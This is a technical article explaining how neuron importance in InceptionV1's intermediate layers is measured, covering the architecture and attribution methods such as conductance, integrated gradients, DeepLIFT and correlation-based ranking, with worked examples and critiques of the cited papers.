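# Measuring the importance of neurons in the intermediate layers of InceptionV1 and comparing it with human judgements

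## InceptionV1, its neurons and what importance means

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier, a neural network that scores a photograph against 1,000 classes, including dog breeds, fish and household objects. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described the design, which won the classification part of that year's ImageNet image recognition challenge. Newer networks outperform it, but it remains one of the most closely examined because researchers have studied many of its internal units, called neurons, one at a time. Researchers can ask how much the network's answers depend on a given neuron, and whether a person can work out what that neuron responds to. The two questions need different methods, and no published study appears to cover both for the same InceptionV1 neurons.

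### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers (red, green and blue), each 224 by 224. A convolutional layer turns one stack of grids into another. For each grid in its output, the layer has a small block of learned weights, the filter, which slides across the input. At every position the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces any negative result with zero. Output channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ is therefore

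$$y_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c,u,v} w_{k,c}(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

where $c$ runs over the input channels and $(u,v)$ over the filter's window. The values that a channel takes for one image form its activation map. If the filter detects edges, the map has high values wherever the image has an edge.

Most writing on InceptionV1 uses "neuron" to mean a whole channel, and the word has that meaning below. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use it for a single position of a channel and call the whole channel a filter. To give a channel a single score, researchers have to pool its positions. Dhamdhere and colleagues add up the positions' scores, while Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *SUMMIT*, a system for visualizing whole classes, take the channel's highest activation.

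The first few layers of InceptionV1 are ordinary convolutions, with pooling steps between them that keep the largest value in each small window and so shrink the grid. What comes out is a stack of 192 channels, each 28 by 28. Here the first Inception module begins. It runs four branches side by side on the same input:

- a 1×1 convolution, which looks at one position at a time and mixes its channels, with 64 outputs;
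- a 1×1 convolution down to 96 channels, then a 3×3 convolution with 128 outputs;
- a 1×1 convolution down to 16 channels, then a 5×5 convolution with 32 outputs;
- a 3×3 max-pooling step, then a 1×1 convolution with 32 outputs.

The module stacks the four results into one output of 256 channels, and the next module takes all 256 as its input. This design was meant to process the image at several scales at once. The narrow 1×1 steps save computation. A 5×5 convolution straight from 192 channels to 32 would need 153,600 weights, but reducing the 192 channels to 16 first brings the total down to 15,872.

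InceptionV1 has nine such modules. Interpretability researchers refer to their joined outputs as mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a and mixed5b, and usually treat these as the layers of the network. After mixed5b the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over its 7×7 grid, and a last linear layer turns the averages $\bar y_k$ into one score per class, the logit. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

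$$z_c=b_c+\sum_{k=1}^{1024} w_{ck}\,\bar y_k,\qquad p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A class's probability can rise because its own logit went up or because the other logits went down, which is one reason to measure a neuron's effect on the logit instead.

During training, Szegedy and colleagues attached two small extra classifiers to the intermediate layers, one after mixed4a and one after mixed4d, to predict the image's class. They removed both after training. They argued that features in the middle of the network should already be good at telling classes apart, since shallower networks did well on the same task. It is therefore not surprising to find neurons tied to particular classes well before the final layers.

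### How many neurons, and in which network

The channel counts below come from the architecture table of the 2014 paper.

| Layer | Grid | 1×1 | 3×3 | 5×5 | Pooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 64 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 128 | 192 | 96 | 64 | 480 |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 192 | 208 | 48 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4b | 14×14 | 160 | 224 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 128 | 256 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
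| mixed4d | 14×14 | 112 | 288 | 64 | 64 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 256 | 320 | 128 | 128 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 384 | 384 | 128 | 128 | 1,024 |

These add up to 5,488. Dhamdhere and colleagues, who introduced a widely used importance score called conductance, give the total as 5,484, probably because their trained copy differs slightly from the published table. Their list of layers also contains a mistake, printing mixed4c twice and omitting mixed4d, but that does not explain the gap, since the layers as printed would give 5,472. A difference of four channels will not change any finding, but it is a first hint that "InceptionV1" can refer to slightly different networks.

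The larger discrepancy is between two copies that researchers can download, which are separately trained networks. One comes with Lucid, a TensorFlow library for visualizing neurons, and most of the neuron-by-neuron work uses it. The other is the GoogLeNet in torchvision, PyTorch's library of vision models. The torchvision documentation describes its weights as "ported from the original paper", but PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* shows a different architecture. The code follows every convolution with batch normalization (a rescaling of activations that became standard only after 2014), and its convolutions have no bias terms of their own. It also has 3×3 filters in the branch where the paper has 5×5 filters, which a comment calls a "known bug". Work on the Lucid copy describes 5×5 filters in that branch, and their weights cannot be loaded into 3×3 filters.

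Neuron numbers do not correspond between separately trained copies of InceptionV1, because the order of channels within a branch is arbitrary. Swapping two channels, along with the weights into and out of them, does not change what the network computes. Neuron 55 of mixed4e in Lucid therefore has no particular relation to neuron 55 of the same layer in torchvision, and a researcher who took importance scores from one copy and human ratings from the other would be pairing them at random. Layer names can differ too. TensorFlow's Slim library calls the nine modules Mixed_3b to Mixed_5c, so its Mixed_4b corresponds to mixed4a in other versions.

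### Why researchers still study a network from 2014

Researchers study InceptionV1 partly out of habit. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) traces a line of work from DeepDream, the psychedelic images that Google researchers produced in 2015 while trying to see what networks had learned, to later pictures of what individual neurons do. One result of that work, *Feature Visualization*, has an appendix where readers can browse the neurons of every mixed layer. By then, tools and a shared set of pictures already existed for InceptionV1, which gave other researchers a good reason to choose it too.

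The other reason is size. In 2020 a group based mainly at OpenAI started the Circuits project, which set out to go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and understand each one together with its connections. The project put the number of neurons at around 10,000, which is many but within reach of a group effort. (That is well above 5,488, so it must include neurons outside the joined outputs. The early convolutions add 320 and the narrow 1×1 steps inside the modules another 1,472. The discarded classifiers may account for some of the rest.)

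In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out three claims that the project hoped to establish, and called them speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input that a neuron, or a combination of neurons in one layer, responds to. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits that people can read as algorithms. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, such as finding curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1. Members of the project later sorted all 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into families, though they spent no more than a few minutes on some of them.

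*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to look for features in the separate branches of mixed4a to mixed4e. Sparse autoencoders are models that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. In the layers after mixed4a, the features of the 5×5 branch mostly concerned animals.

InceptionV1 is still not a good stand-in for current vision models. The torchvision version has 6.6 million parameters, and its top prediction is correct for 69.8% of ImageNet images. (The 6.67% error rate that won the 2014 contest allowed five predictions per image and came from combining seven networks over 144 crops of each image. By the same measure, one network with one crop had an error rate of 10.07%.) Today's leading systems that take images as input are mostly transformers, a different architecture, with far more parameters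 and training data. How far findings about InceptionV1's neurons apply to them is an open question, and the anecdotal evidence for the third Circuits claim comes entirely from convolutional networks of the same era as InceptionV1.

### Looking at a neuron

There are two basic ways to find out what a neuron responds to. One is to run a large set of photographs through the network and collect those that activate the neuron most. The other is feature visualization, which synthesizes an image. A program starts from random noise, computes how to change each pixel to raise the neuron's activation, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times.

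Top-activating photographs and synthesized images make up for each other's weaknesses. If a photograph of a dog on grass activates a neuron, the cause is ambiguous, because the neuron could be responding to the dog or the grass. Olah and colleagues point out that the link is causal in a synthesized image, where everything is there because it raised the activation. But *Feature Visualization* points out that optimization usually produces one extreme example, whereas a dataset shows a range of inputs, including those that activate the neuron only moderately. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether either kind of picture helps them predict a neuron's behaviour.

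For some neurons the two methods agree. A family of neurons in mixed3b responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Both the synthesized images and the photographs show curves. When Olah and colleagues rotated a photograph that activated one of these neurons, that neuron's activation fell and the activation of the neuron with the neighbouring orientation rose.

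Other neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Its visualization shows whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no feature that they share. Polysemantic neurons also make connections hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for 25 different relations. Olah and colleagues suspect that polysemantic neurons save space. In mixed4c they found a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Since cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still tell them apart. Olah and colleagues call this superposition.

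A clear picture of what a neuron responds to doesn't show whether the network's answers depend on that neuron. A neuron can respond only to curves while later layers give its output almost no weight. Neuron 55 could be essential to recognizing sports cars even though its picture is muddled. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticized earlier visualization work because it did not identify how important a unit was. It also tended not to work for every unit, so nobody could be sure that it had covered the important ones. Olah and colleagues report a more pessimistic view from the sceptical literature, that the meaningful features in a network matter less than the uninterpretable ones. Testing that view requires a measure of importance that doesn't depend on what a neuron's picture looks like.

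### Four choices behind the word "important"

Consider a hypothetical neuron in mixed4e that responds to black and white stripes on an animal's flank. Its activation is about 8 on photographs of zebras and zero on almost everything else. Through the later layers, it adds about 5 to the zebra logit and subtracts about 3 from the logit for sorrel, a class of reddish-brown horses. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class. Suppose that the network classifies 45 of the 50 zebras correctly, but only 20 when this neuron is held at zero, and that no other prediction changes.

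Accuracy on zebras has fallen from 90% to 40%. Over all 50,000 validation images, there are 25 new errors, which lower overall accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. The neuron's importance therefore depends on which *output* we measure, such as class accuracy, overall accuracy, a logit or the activation of a neuron in a later layer.

The choice of images matters just as much, even when the output is fixed. The neuron's average effect on the zebra logit is 5 over the zebra photographs but only 0.005 over the whole validation set, because the neuron is inactive on nearly all the images in that set.

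A neuron's measured importance also depends on the *comparison state*, the value at which we hold the neuron for comparison. Holding it at zero removes the stripes signal altogether and measures what the neuron's presence contributes. Holding it at its average over zebra photographs, about 8, measures what its variation from one zebra to the next contributes. Both procedures are legitimate, but the second would barely change the logit for a typical zebra, and one might conclude from it that the neuron does nothing.

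The last choice is whether to keep the *sign* of each effect. The stripes neuron raises the zebra logit and lowers the sorrel logit. These effects sum to 2 with their signs and 8 without. Signed scores can also cancel out over a set of images, so a neuron that raises a logit on half of them and lowers it on the other half can score near zero.

Published scores differ in the output they use, whether they cover one image or a class, whether they keep the sign, and what they compare against, sometimes within a single paper. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the logit of the class the network ranks first for an image. Some of their experiments score single images and others average over a class. They keep the sign because a ReLU activation is never negative, even when the neuron counts against the prediction. Their conductance score compares the image with a baseline input, for which they suggest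 a black image. However, when they check the score by switching a neuron off, they set its activation to zero, which may not be its activation on a black image.

Hohman and colleagues use "importance" differently. Their system counts how many images of a class have a given neuron among the most active in its layer, and combines this with a count of the strongest signals passing from one layer to the next. For the tench, a yellow-brown fish, it picked out a neuron that responds to hands holding a fish, presumably because anglers like to pose with their catch. The network may well rely on the hands, but both counts measure strong activity, not how the tench logit changes when the neuron is turned off. A neuron can be highly active on every photograph of a tench and still have little effect on the tench logit if the weights leading from it to the logit are small or cancel out.

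## Attribution scores for hidden neurons

An attribution method divides a network's output among the parts that produced it. For a photograph of a zebra, it might assign 2.1 of the zebra logit to one neuron in mixed4e and −0.4 to another. Most methods use gradients, because backpropagation (the procedure also used to train the network) computes them for a whole layer in a single pass. Switching neurons off one at a time takes a separate run for each neuron, or 832 runs per image for mixed4e alone.

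In the formulas below, $F(x)$ is the output of interest for an image $x$, usually a logit, and $y_j$ is the activation at one position of one neuron. The gradient $\partial F/\partial y_j$ is the rate at which the output changes as we change that activation and hold the rest of the layer fixed. A neuron in mixed4e has 196 positions, and its score is the sum of the scores at those positions.

### Activation and gradient times activation

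The crudest score is the activation itself, $y_j(x)$, which may not reflect a neuron's effect on the logit. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested how much this matters in VGG16, another ImageNet classifier from 2014. For one class at a time, they chose a set of neurons from a layer of 4,096, either by average activation or by a gradient score they call influence. They then set the layer's other neurons to zero and measured what share of the class's images the network still recognized.

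For chainsaws, the full network recognized 14% of the images, the best activation-based set 21% and the best influence-based set 71%. Influence also won on the other four classes, and activation-based sets of about 1% of the neurons recognized nothing at all. (Leino and colleagues tuned the size of each set to maximize recognition, so the gain over the full network is flattering. The gap between the two ways of choosing is more informative.)

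A common improvement multiplies the activation by the gradient:

$$\mathrm{GA}_j(x)=y_j(x)\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial y_j}$$

This score is a linear estimate of how much the output would fall if the activation dropped to zero. It is exact when the rest of the network is linear, as it is after mixed5b, where only averaging and one linear layer remain. There, neuron $k$'s score for class $c$, summed over its 49 positions, is $w_{ck}\bar y_k$, which is its term in the logit. Neurons in earlier layers have ReLUs and max-pooling between them and the logit, so the slope may change as the activation drops to zero.

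Saturation is one way the guess can fail. Take a network with a single input $x$, a hidden neuron $y=2x$ and an output $z=\min(y,1)$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, entirely through $y$. But at $x=1$ the activation is 2, past the point where the output stops rising, so the gradient is zero and so is gradient times activation. The example comes from Dhamdhere and colleagues, who print $\max(y,1)$ instead. That function is flat near $x=0$ and still rising at $x=1$, so it doesn't saturate at $x=1$ as the example requires.

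The guess can also be too large. Let $y=x$ and let the output be $\max(y-1,0)$, a neuron with a threshold at 1. At an input of $1+\epsilon$ the output is $\epsilon$, but the gradient is 1, so the score is $1+\epsilon$. (Dhamdhere and colleagues give the input as $1-\epsilon$, but the gradient there is zero and so is the score.) The score leaves out the bias of −1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced the DeepLIFT method, has the same example with a threshold at 10, where gradient times input assigns $10+\epsilon$ to the input and −10 to the bias. In a network with many biases, such as the Lucid copy of InceptionV1, the scores in a layer can therefore add up to something quite different from the logit.

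### Internal influence

Leino and colleagues leave out the activation and average the gradient instead. They cut the network at a layer, so that $y=h(x)$ is the layer's activations and $F=g(y)$ is everything after them, and define the influence of $y_j$ as

$$\chi_j(F,P)=\int \frac{\partial g}{\partial y_j}\bigg|_{h(x)}P(x)\,dx$$

where $P$ is a distribution over images. If $P$ is a single image, this is the plain gradient. If it covers all cat photographs, the score describes what matters for cats in general. The choice of $F$ is just as free. To find what distinguishes sports cars from convertibles, Leino and colleagues set $F$ to the difference between the two class scores. In a middle layer of VGG16, the most influential neuron then mostly picked out the car's roof.

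The formula follows from three axioms. First, in a linear model, an input's influence must equal its coefficient. Second, if two functions have the same gradient with respect to an input on every image in $P$, that input must have the same influence in both, so the network's behaviour on images that never occur has no effect. Third, if we mix two sets of images, an input's influence on the mixture must be the average of its influences on the two sets, weighted by each set's share of the mixture. Only the average gradient satisfies all three axioms. Two more axioms extend the result from inputs to hidden neurons.

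The formula does not account for how active the neuron is. The influence of a mixed5b neuron on class $c$ is its weight $w_{ck}$, whatever the image. If that layer had a stripes detector, it would have the same influence on the zebra logit for a photograph of a teapot as for one of a zebra.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can have the wrong sign. They take $P$ to be uniform on the line from a baseline $x'$ to the image, and consider a hidden neuron $y=-x$ followed by an output equal to $y$. When $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, but the gradient of the output with respect to $y$ is +1 throughout. A ReLU neuron can't have a negative activation, but the same problem occurs with $y=\max(0,1-x)$, which drops from 1 to 0. In an image classifier, such a neuron would be more active on the baseline than on the photograph.

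Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron, whereas attribution measures how much of the output is due to it. A score of +1 is then correct, because raising the neuron's activation would raise the output. They also find it "difficult to get behind" the demand that scores add up to the change in output. They point out that game theorists use two indices of voting power, only one of which has this property, and that the appropriate choice depends on how independently the voters act. I think this answers the objection that the sign is wrong, but not the practical question.

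Measuring what share of a logit a neuron supplied requires a score in the logit's units, which influence doesn't provide.

### Integrated gradients and conductance

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by looking at the gradient along a whole path instead of at one point. Their method, integrated gradients, was for input pixels. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, for which they suggest black, and moves in a straight line to the actual image. With a black baseline, every picture along the way is a dimmed copy of the photograph. Pixel $i$ receives

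$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. This is because a small step $d\alpha$ along the line changes $F$ by $\sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x_i-x'_i)\,d\alpha$, and adding up these changes gives the total change. Completeness gives a score of 2.1 a definite meaning. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions".

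Conductance, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, is the part of this attribution that flows through a given hidden neuron. By the chain rule, a pixel's effect on the output is the sum of its effects through each neuron in a layer, and conductance keeps just one term of that sum:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{j}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{Cond}^{j}(x)=\sum_i\mathrm{Cond}^{j}_i(x)$$

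The version with a subscript $i$ shows which pixels a neuron draws on. The total over pixels is the neuron's importance. Completeness carries over, because summing over all the neurons in the layer puts the chain rule back together:

$$\sum_j\mathrm{Cond}^{j}(x)=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\sum_j\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha=\sum_i\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

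The middle step requires that the image affect the output only through the layer. A complete mixed layer of InceptionV1 meets this condition, but a single branch of a module doesn't, since the other three branches carry information around it. The scores in each mixed layer also add up to the same total. If the logit is 14 on a photograph and 2 on the black image, the scores of the 256 neurons in mixed3a add up to the difference of 12, and so do those of the 832 neurons in mixed4e. Adding scores across layers would therefore count the difference more than once.

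Dhamdhere and colleagues computed conductances for InceptionV1 and found some neurons that scored highly on images of quite different classes. Neuron 52 of mixed3a picked out glare, and neuron 76 of mixed4c picked out red regions. They also tested whether each score finds neurons that characterize a class. They took four sets of five classes, ranked the neurons by their scores on about 30 images per class, and trained a simple linear classifier on the top few. On about 20 other images per class, its average accuracy over the four sets was as follows (guessing would give 20%):

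| Score used to choose neurons | 5 neurons | 10 neurons | 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 72.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

Conductance does best, most clearly when the classifier uses only five neurons. With 20, it has a small lead over gradient times activation, about three points on roughly 400 test images. Even better numbers would not show that InceptionV1 uses these neurons, because a neuron can be a good predictor of a class even if the network makes no use of it.

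### A cheaper way to compute conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues reported that their computation scaled badly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found that most of the work was unnecessary. Write the path as $x_i(\alpha)=x'_i+\alpha(x_i-x'_i)$. Then $x_i-x'_i$ is just $dx_i/d\alpha$, the speed at which pixel $i$ changes. Substituting this into the total conductance and moving the sum inside the integral gives

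$$\mathrm{Cond}^{j}(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\left(\sum_i\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\frac{dx_i}{d\alpha}\right)d\alpha=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{dy_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The expression in brackets equals the rate at which the neuron's activation changes, by the chain rule, so the pixels no longer appear in the formula. The result is the formula for path integrated gradients, which generalizes integrated gradients to allow curved paths. Here the "inputs" are the layer's activations, and the path is the curve they trace as the image goes from the baseline to the photograph.

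Shrikumar and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over $n$ steps. With $x^{(s)}=x'+\frac{s}{n}(x-x')$,

$$\mathrm{Cond}^{j}(x)\approx\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac{\partial F(x^{(s)})}{\partial y_j}\Big(y_j(x^{(s)})-y_j(x^{(s-1)})\Big)$$

As a procedure:

1. Make the images $x^{(0)},\dots,x^{(n)}$, from the baseline to the photograph.
2. Run each image through the network and store the layer's activations.
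3. For every image except the baseline, run one backward pass from $F$ to the layer and store the gradients.
4. At each step, multiply the gradient by the change in activation since the previous image, and add up the products.
5. Sum over the positions of each neuron.

The original formula needs the derivative of each hidden neuron with respect to every pixel value, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 of these values. With ordinary backpropagation, this requires another backward pass for each neuron at every step. The new sum replaces these derivatives with differences between activations that the forward passes have already produced. It needs only one backward pass per step, which stops at the hidden layer and computes the output's gradient with respect to every neuron there.

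In the saturation example, five steps work out like this:

| Step | $x$ | $y$ | Gradient of $z$ | Change in $y$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The total is 0.8, whereas gradient times activation gave 0. It falls short of 1 because the output stops rising partway through the third step, and the sum uses only the gradient at the end of each step. With 25 steps, $y$ rises by 0.08 at a time and twelve steps end below 1, so the total is 0.96, and it approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. Completeness provides a check, because if the total of the scores in a layer is far from $F(x)-F(x')$, the sum needs more steps. For ordinary integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number at 20 to 300. Conductance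 also fixes the overshoot example, since the gradient is zero until $y$ reaches 1 and only the last $\epsilon$ of the rise counts.

Along a straight-line path, pixel values change steadily, but a hidden neuron can become active on a half-bright photograph and return to zero on the full one. Suppose that $y_1=4x(1-x)$, $y_2=x$ and $F=y_1y_2$, with $x$ going from 0 to 1. Neuron $y_1$ and the output are both zero on the baseline and the final input. Yet the conductance of $y_1$ is $\int_0^1 x\cdot4(1-2x)\,dx=-\tfrac{2}{3}$, and that of $y_2$ is $+\tfrac{2}{3}$. The scores sum to zero, which matches the change in output, but $y_1$ gets a sizeable negative score for an input on which it is inactive. Interpreting conductance as the effect of returning a neuron to its baseline value would be wrong here, because $y_1$ is already at that value.

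### How much the axioms prove

Part of the appeal of integrated gradients is a claim that it follows from a few reasonable requirements. Besides completeness, Sundararajan and colleagues ask that:

- an input gets a non-zero score if it is the only difference between image and baseline and the output differs (sensitivity);
- an input that the function doesn't depend on gets zero;
- scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of the scores;
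- two networks that compute the same function give the same scores (implementation invariance).

They argued that only path methods meet the requirements for completeness, unused inputs, weighted sums and implementation invariance, and that the straight line is the only single path that also treats interchangeable inputs alike. For this argument, they used a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its users.

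Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the theorem doesn't transfer to neural networks as stated. In the economic setting, costs never fall when demand rises, and nobody pays a negative share. Neural networks have no such restriction, so paths can double back. For example, let $F=x_1x_2$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. Suppose the path starts along the $x_1$ axis, goes once around the edge of the unit square, and then follows the first two sides again to $(1,1)$. This path gives $x_1$ a score of −1 and $x_2$ a score of 2. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but $x_1$ has a negative score even though raising it never lowers $F$. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom that scores must not be negative when the function never decreases.

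They also point out that completeness implies sensitivity only for paths that don't double back. This matters more for hidden neurons than for pixels, since activations in a hidden layer often double back, as $y_1$ did above. Dhamdhere and colleagues claimed only that conductance was a natural extension of integrated gradients to hidden neurons, not that it was the only reasonable one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, cautions that even for pixels, each proof of uniqueness fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance.

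The scores have another weakness, whichever axioms are used to justify them. For example, a ReLU network can compute $\min(y_1,y_2)$ from two neurons as $y_1-\max(0,y_1-y_2)$. If both activations rise in proportion from a baseline of zero, $y_1$ gets all the credit when they reach 1 and 1.01, and $y_2$ gets it all when they reach 1.01 and 1. A barely visible change to the image could therefore swap the scores of two neurons that the output depends on equally. Shapley values, which average over different orders of adding the neurons, would give each about half the credit.

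### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT avoids the integral. It compares each neuron's activation on the image with its activation on a reference input, and passes credit back through the network in a single sweep. At a nonlinearity with one input, its Rescale rule replaces the gradient with a ratio of differences:

$$m=\frac{\Delta\,\text{output}}{\Delta\,\text{input}}$$

In the saturation example, $y$ rises by 2 and $z$ by 1, so $m=\tfrac12$ and $y$ gets a score of $2\times\tfrac12=1$. The sum over steps only approaches this exact value.

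However, the method lacks implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function can give different scores. Suppose that two neurons $a$ and $b$ go from 0 to 3 and from 0 to 1, and that the rest of the network computes either $\max(0,\,a-1-b)$ or $\max(0,\,\max(0,a-1)-b)$. The two expressions are equal for all nonnegative activations. In the first, the quantity inside the maximum rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so $m=\tfrac12$ and the scores are 1.5 for $a$ and −0.5 for $b$. In the second, the inner maximum passes on 2 of $a$'s 3 units and the outer one has $m=1$, so the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients along a straight line gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both expressions.

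Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which holds for gradients but not in general for ratios of finite differences. The problem may not matter to someone comparing neurons within one fixed copy of InceptionV1, but it should matter to someone who wants to know what the function itself depends on, because a rewritten copy would give different numbers.

DeepLIFT is much faster than conductance. On a small handwritten-digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues needed about 15 seconds for DeepLIFT, compared with 564 seconds for conductance with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, though they note that better batching would narrow the gap. They also cite earlier experiments in which the Rescale rule and integrated gradients gave very similar scores, so the lost guarantee may matter little in practice. DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, for cases that both Rescale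 and integrated gradients handle badly, and by default it applies this rule to fully connected layers. InceptionV1 has only one such layer, at the very end, so the default would be almost entirely Rescale.

### Ranking neurons by correlation

Gradients aren't the only way to rank neurons. Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman (2021), in *PCACE*, define a neuron's importance as the strongest correlation they can find between its activation map and the class score. They run a few hundred images of one class through the network, treat every position in the map as a separate variable, and compress these variables with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most. An algorithm called alternating conditional expectation then looks for the transformations $\theta$ and $\phi_i$ that maximize

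$$\mathrm{corr}\Big(\theta(F),\ \sum_i\phi_i(u_i)\Big)$$

where $F$ is the logit and the $u_i$ are the compressed variables. The absolute value of the result, between 0 and 1, is the neuron's score. Because the transformations can be curved, the method catches relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss.

Surprisingly, the neuron ranked second for Egyptian cats in the first layer of ResNet-18, a later convolutional network, responded to whatever was next to the cat, while a neuron that consistently focused on the cat ranked last. Casacuberta and colleagues found the same tendency in VGG16, and take it as evidence that networks encode more about an image than its main object.

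A correlation doesn't show that the network uses a neuron. If two neurons both respond to whiskers and later layers give weight to only one of them, both will correlate with the cat logit. Correlation can also miss a neuron that the network does use. A neuron that adds 5 to the logit of every cat has no correlation with differences among cats, just as holding the stripes neuron at its zebra average made it look useless. This could explain why the neuron that focuses on the cat came last, although nobody has checked. Casacuberta and colleagues leave testing the ranking by removing the top-ranked neurons to future work, and they did not apply the method to InceptionV1.

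### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, conductance and DeepLIFT all depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. A black image meets this condition for class probabilities but may not for logits, because a probability near zero only means that a logit is low relative to the others. For logits, which Dhamdhere and colleagues use, it is safer to read the scores as shares of the difference between the image's logit and the baseline's.

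Another well-known problem with a black baseline is that the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel. As Lundstrom and colleagues point out, the pixels of a blackbird therefore get no credit for its identification. Hidden neurons can have a similar problem. Imagine a mixed5b neuron that responds to dark surfaces, with an average activation of 4 on a photograph of a blackbird, 4 on a black image and 0 on a white one, and a weight of 0.5 to the relevant logit. Since that part of the network is linear, the neuron's conductance is the weight times the change in average activation. The conductance is 0 with a black baseline and 2 with a white one. Both values are correct, but someone who saw only the first would conclude that the neuron didn't matter.

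Lundstrom and colleagues list several ways researchers have proposed to get around this: averaging over a black and a white baseline, using training images as baselines, adding random noise, and following a path that gradually removes blur instead of brightening the picture. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) sets out the slightly different form completeness takes with many baselines, where the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one picture but makes the comparison harder to state. A score relative to black is a comparison with no light at all, while a score relative to a thousand training photographs is a comparison with a typical photograph, so a neuron that is active on most photographs will score lower against the photographs.

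Leino and colleagues are also concerned that the pictures between the baseline and the image may be unlike anything in the training data. The network's gradients on a photograph at 5% brightness count as much as its gradients on the original photograph.

### Relevance patching in language models

The most recent comparison of such scores was made on language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. Each example pairs two openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and $F$ is the difference between the logits of the plural and singular verbs. They scored the neurons on 300 pairs and selected the highest-scoring ones. On 40 other pairs, they then held all the other neurons at their average activations and measured how much of the logit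 difference remained.

Their preferred score, relevance patching (RelP), multiplies a change in activation by a gradient taken from a simplified copy of the model, in which they freeze the parts that make the model nonlinear. For example, the model's activation function multiplies its input $v$ by a gate $\sigma(v)$ between 0 and 1, and they treat the gate's current value as a constant. They also halve the gradient where two signals multiply each other, which preserves completeness. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas they used ten for integrated gradients, and it gave better circuits in almost all settings. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour nearly perfectly.

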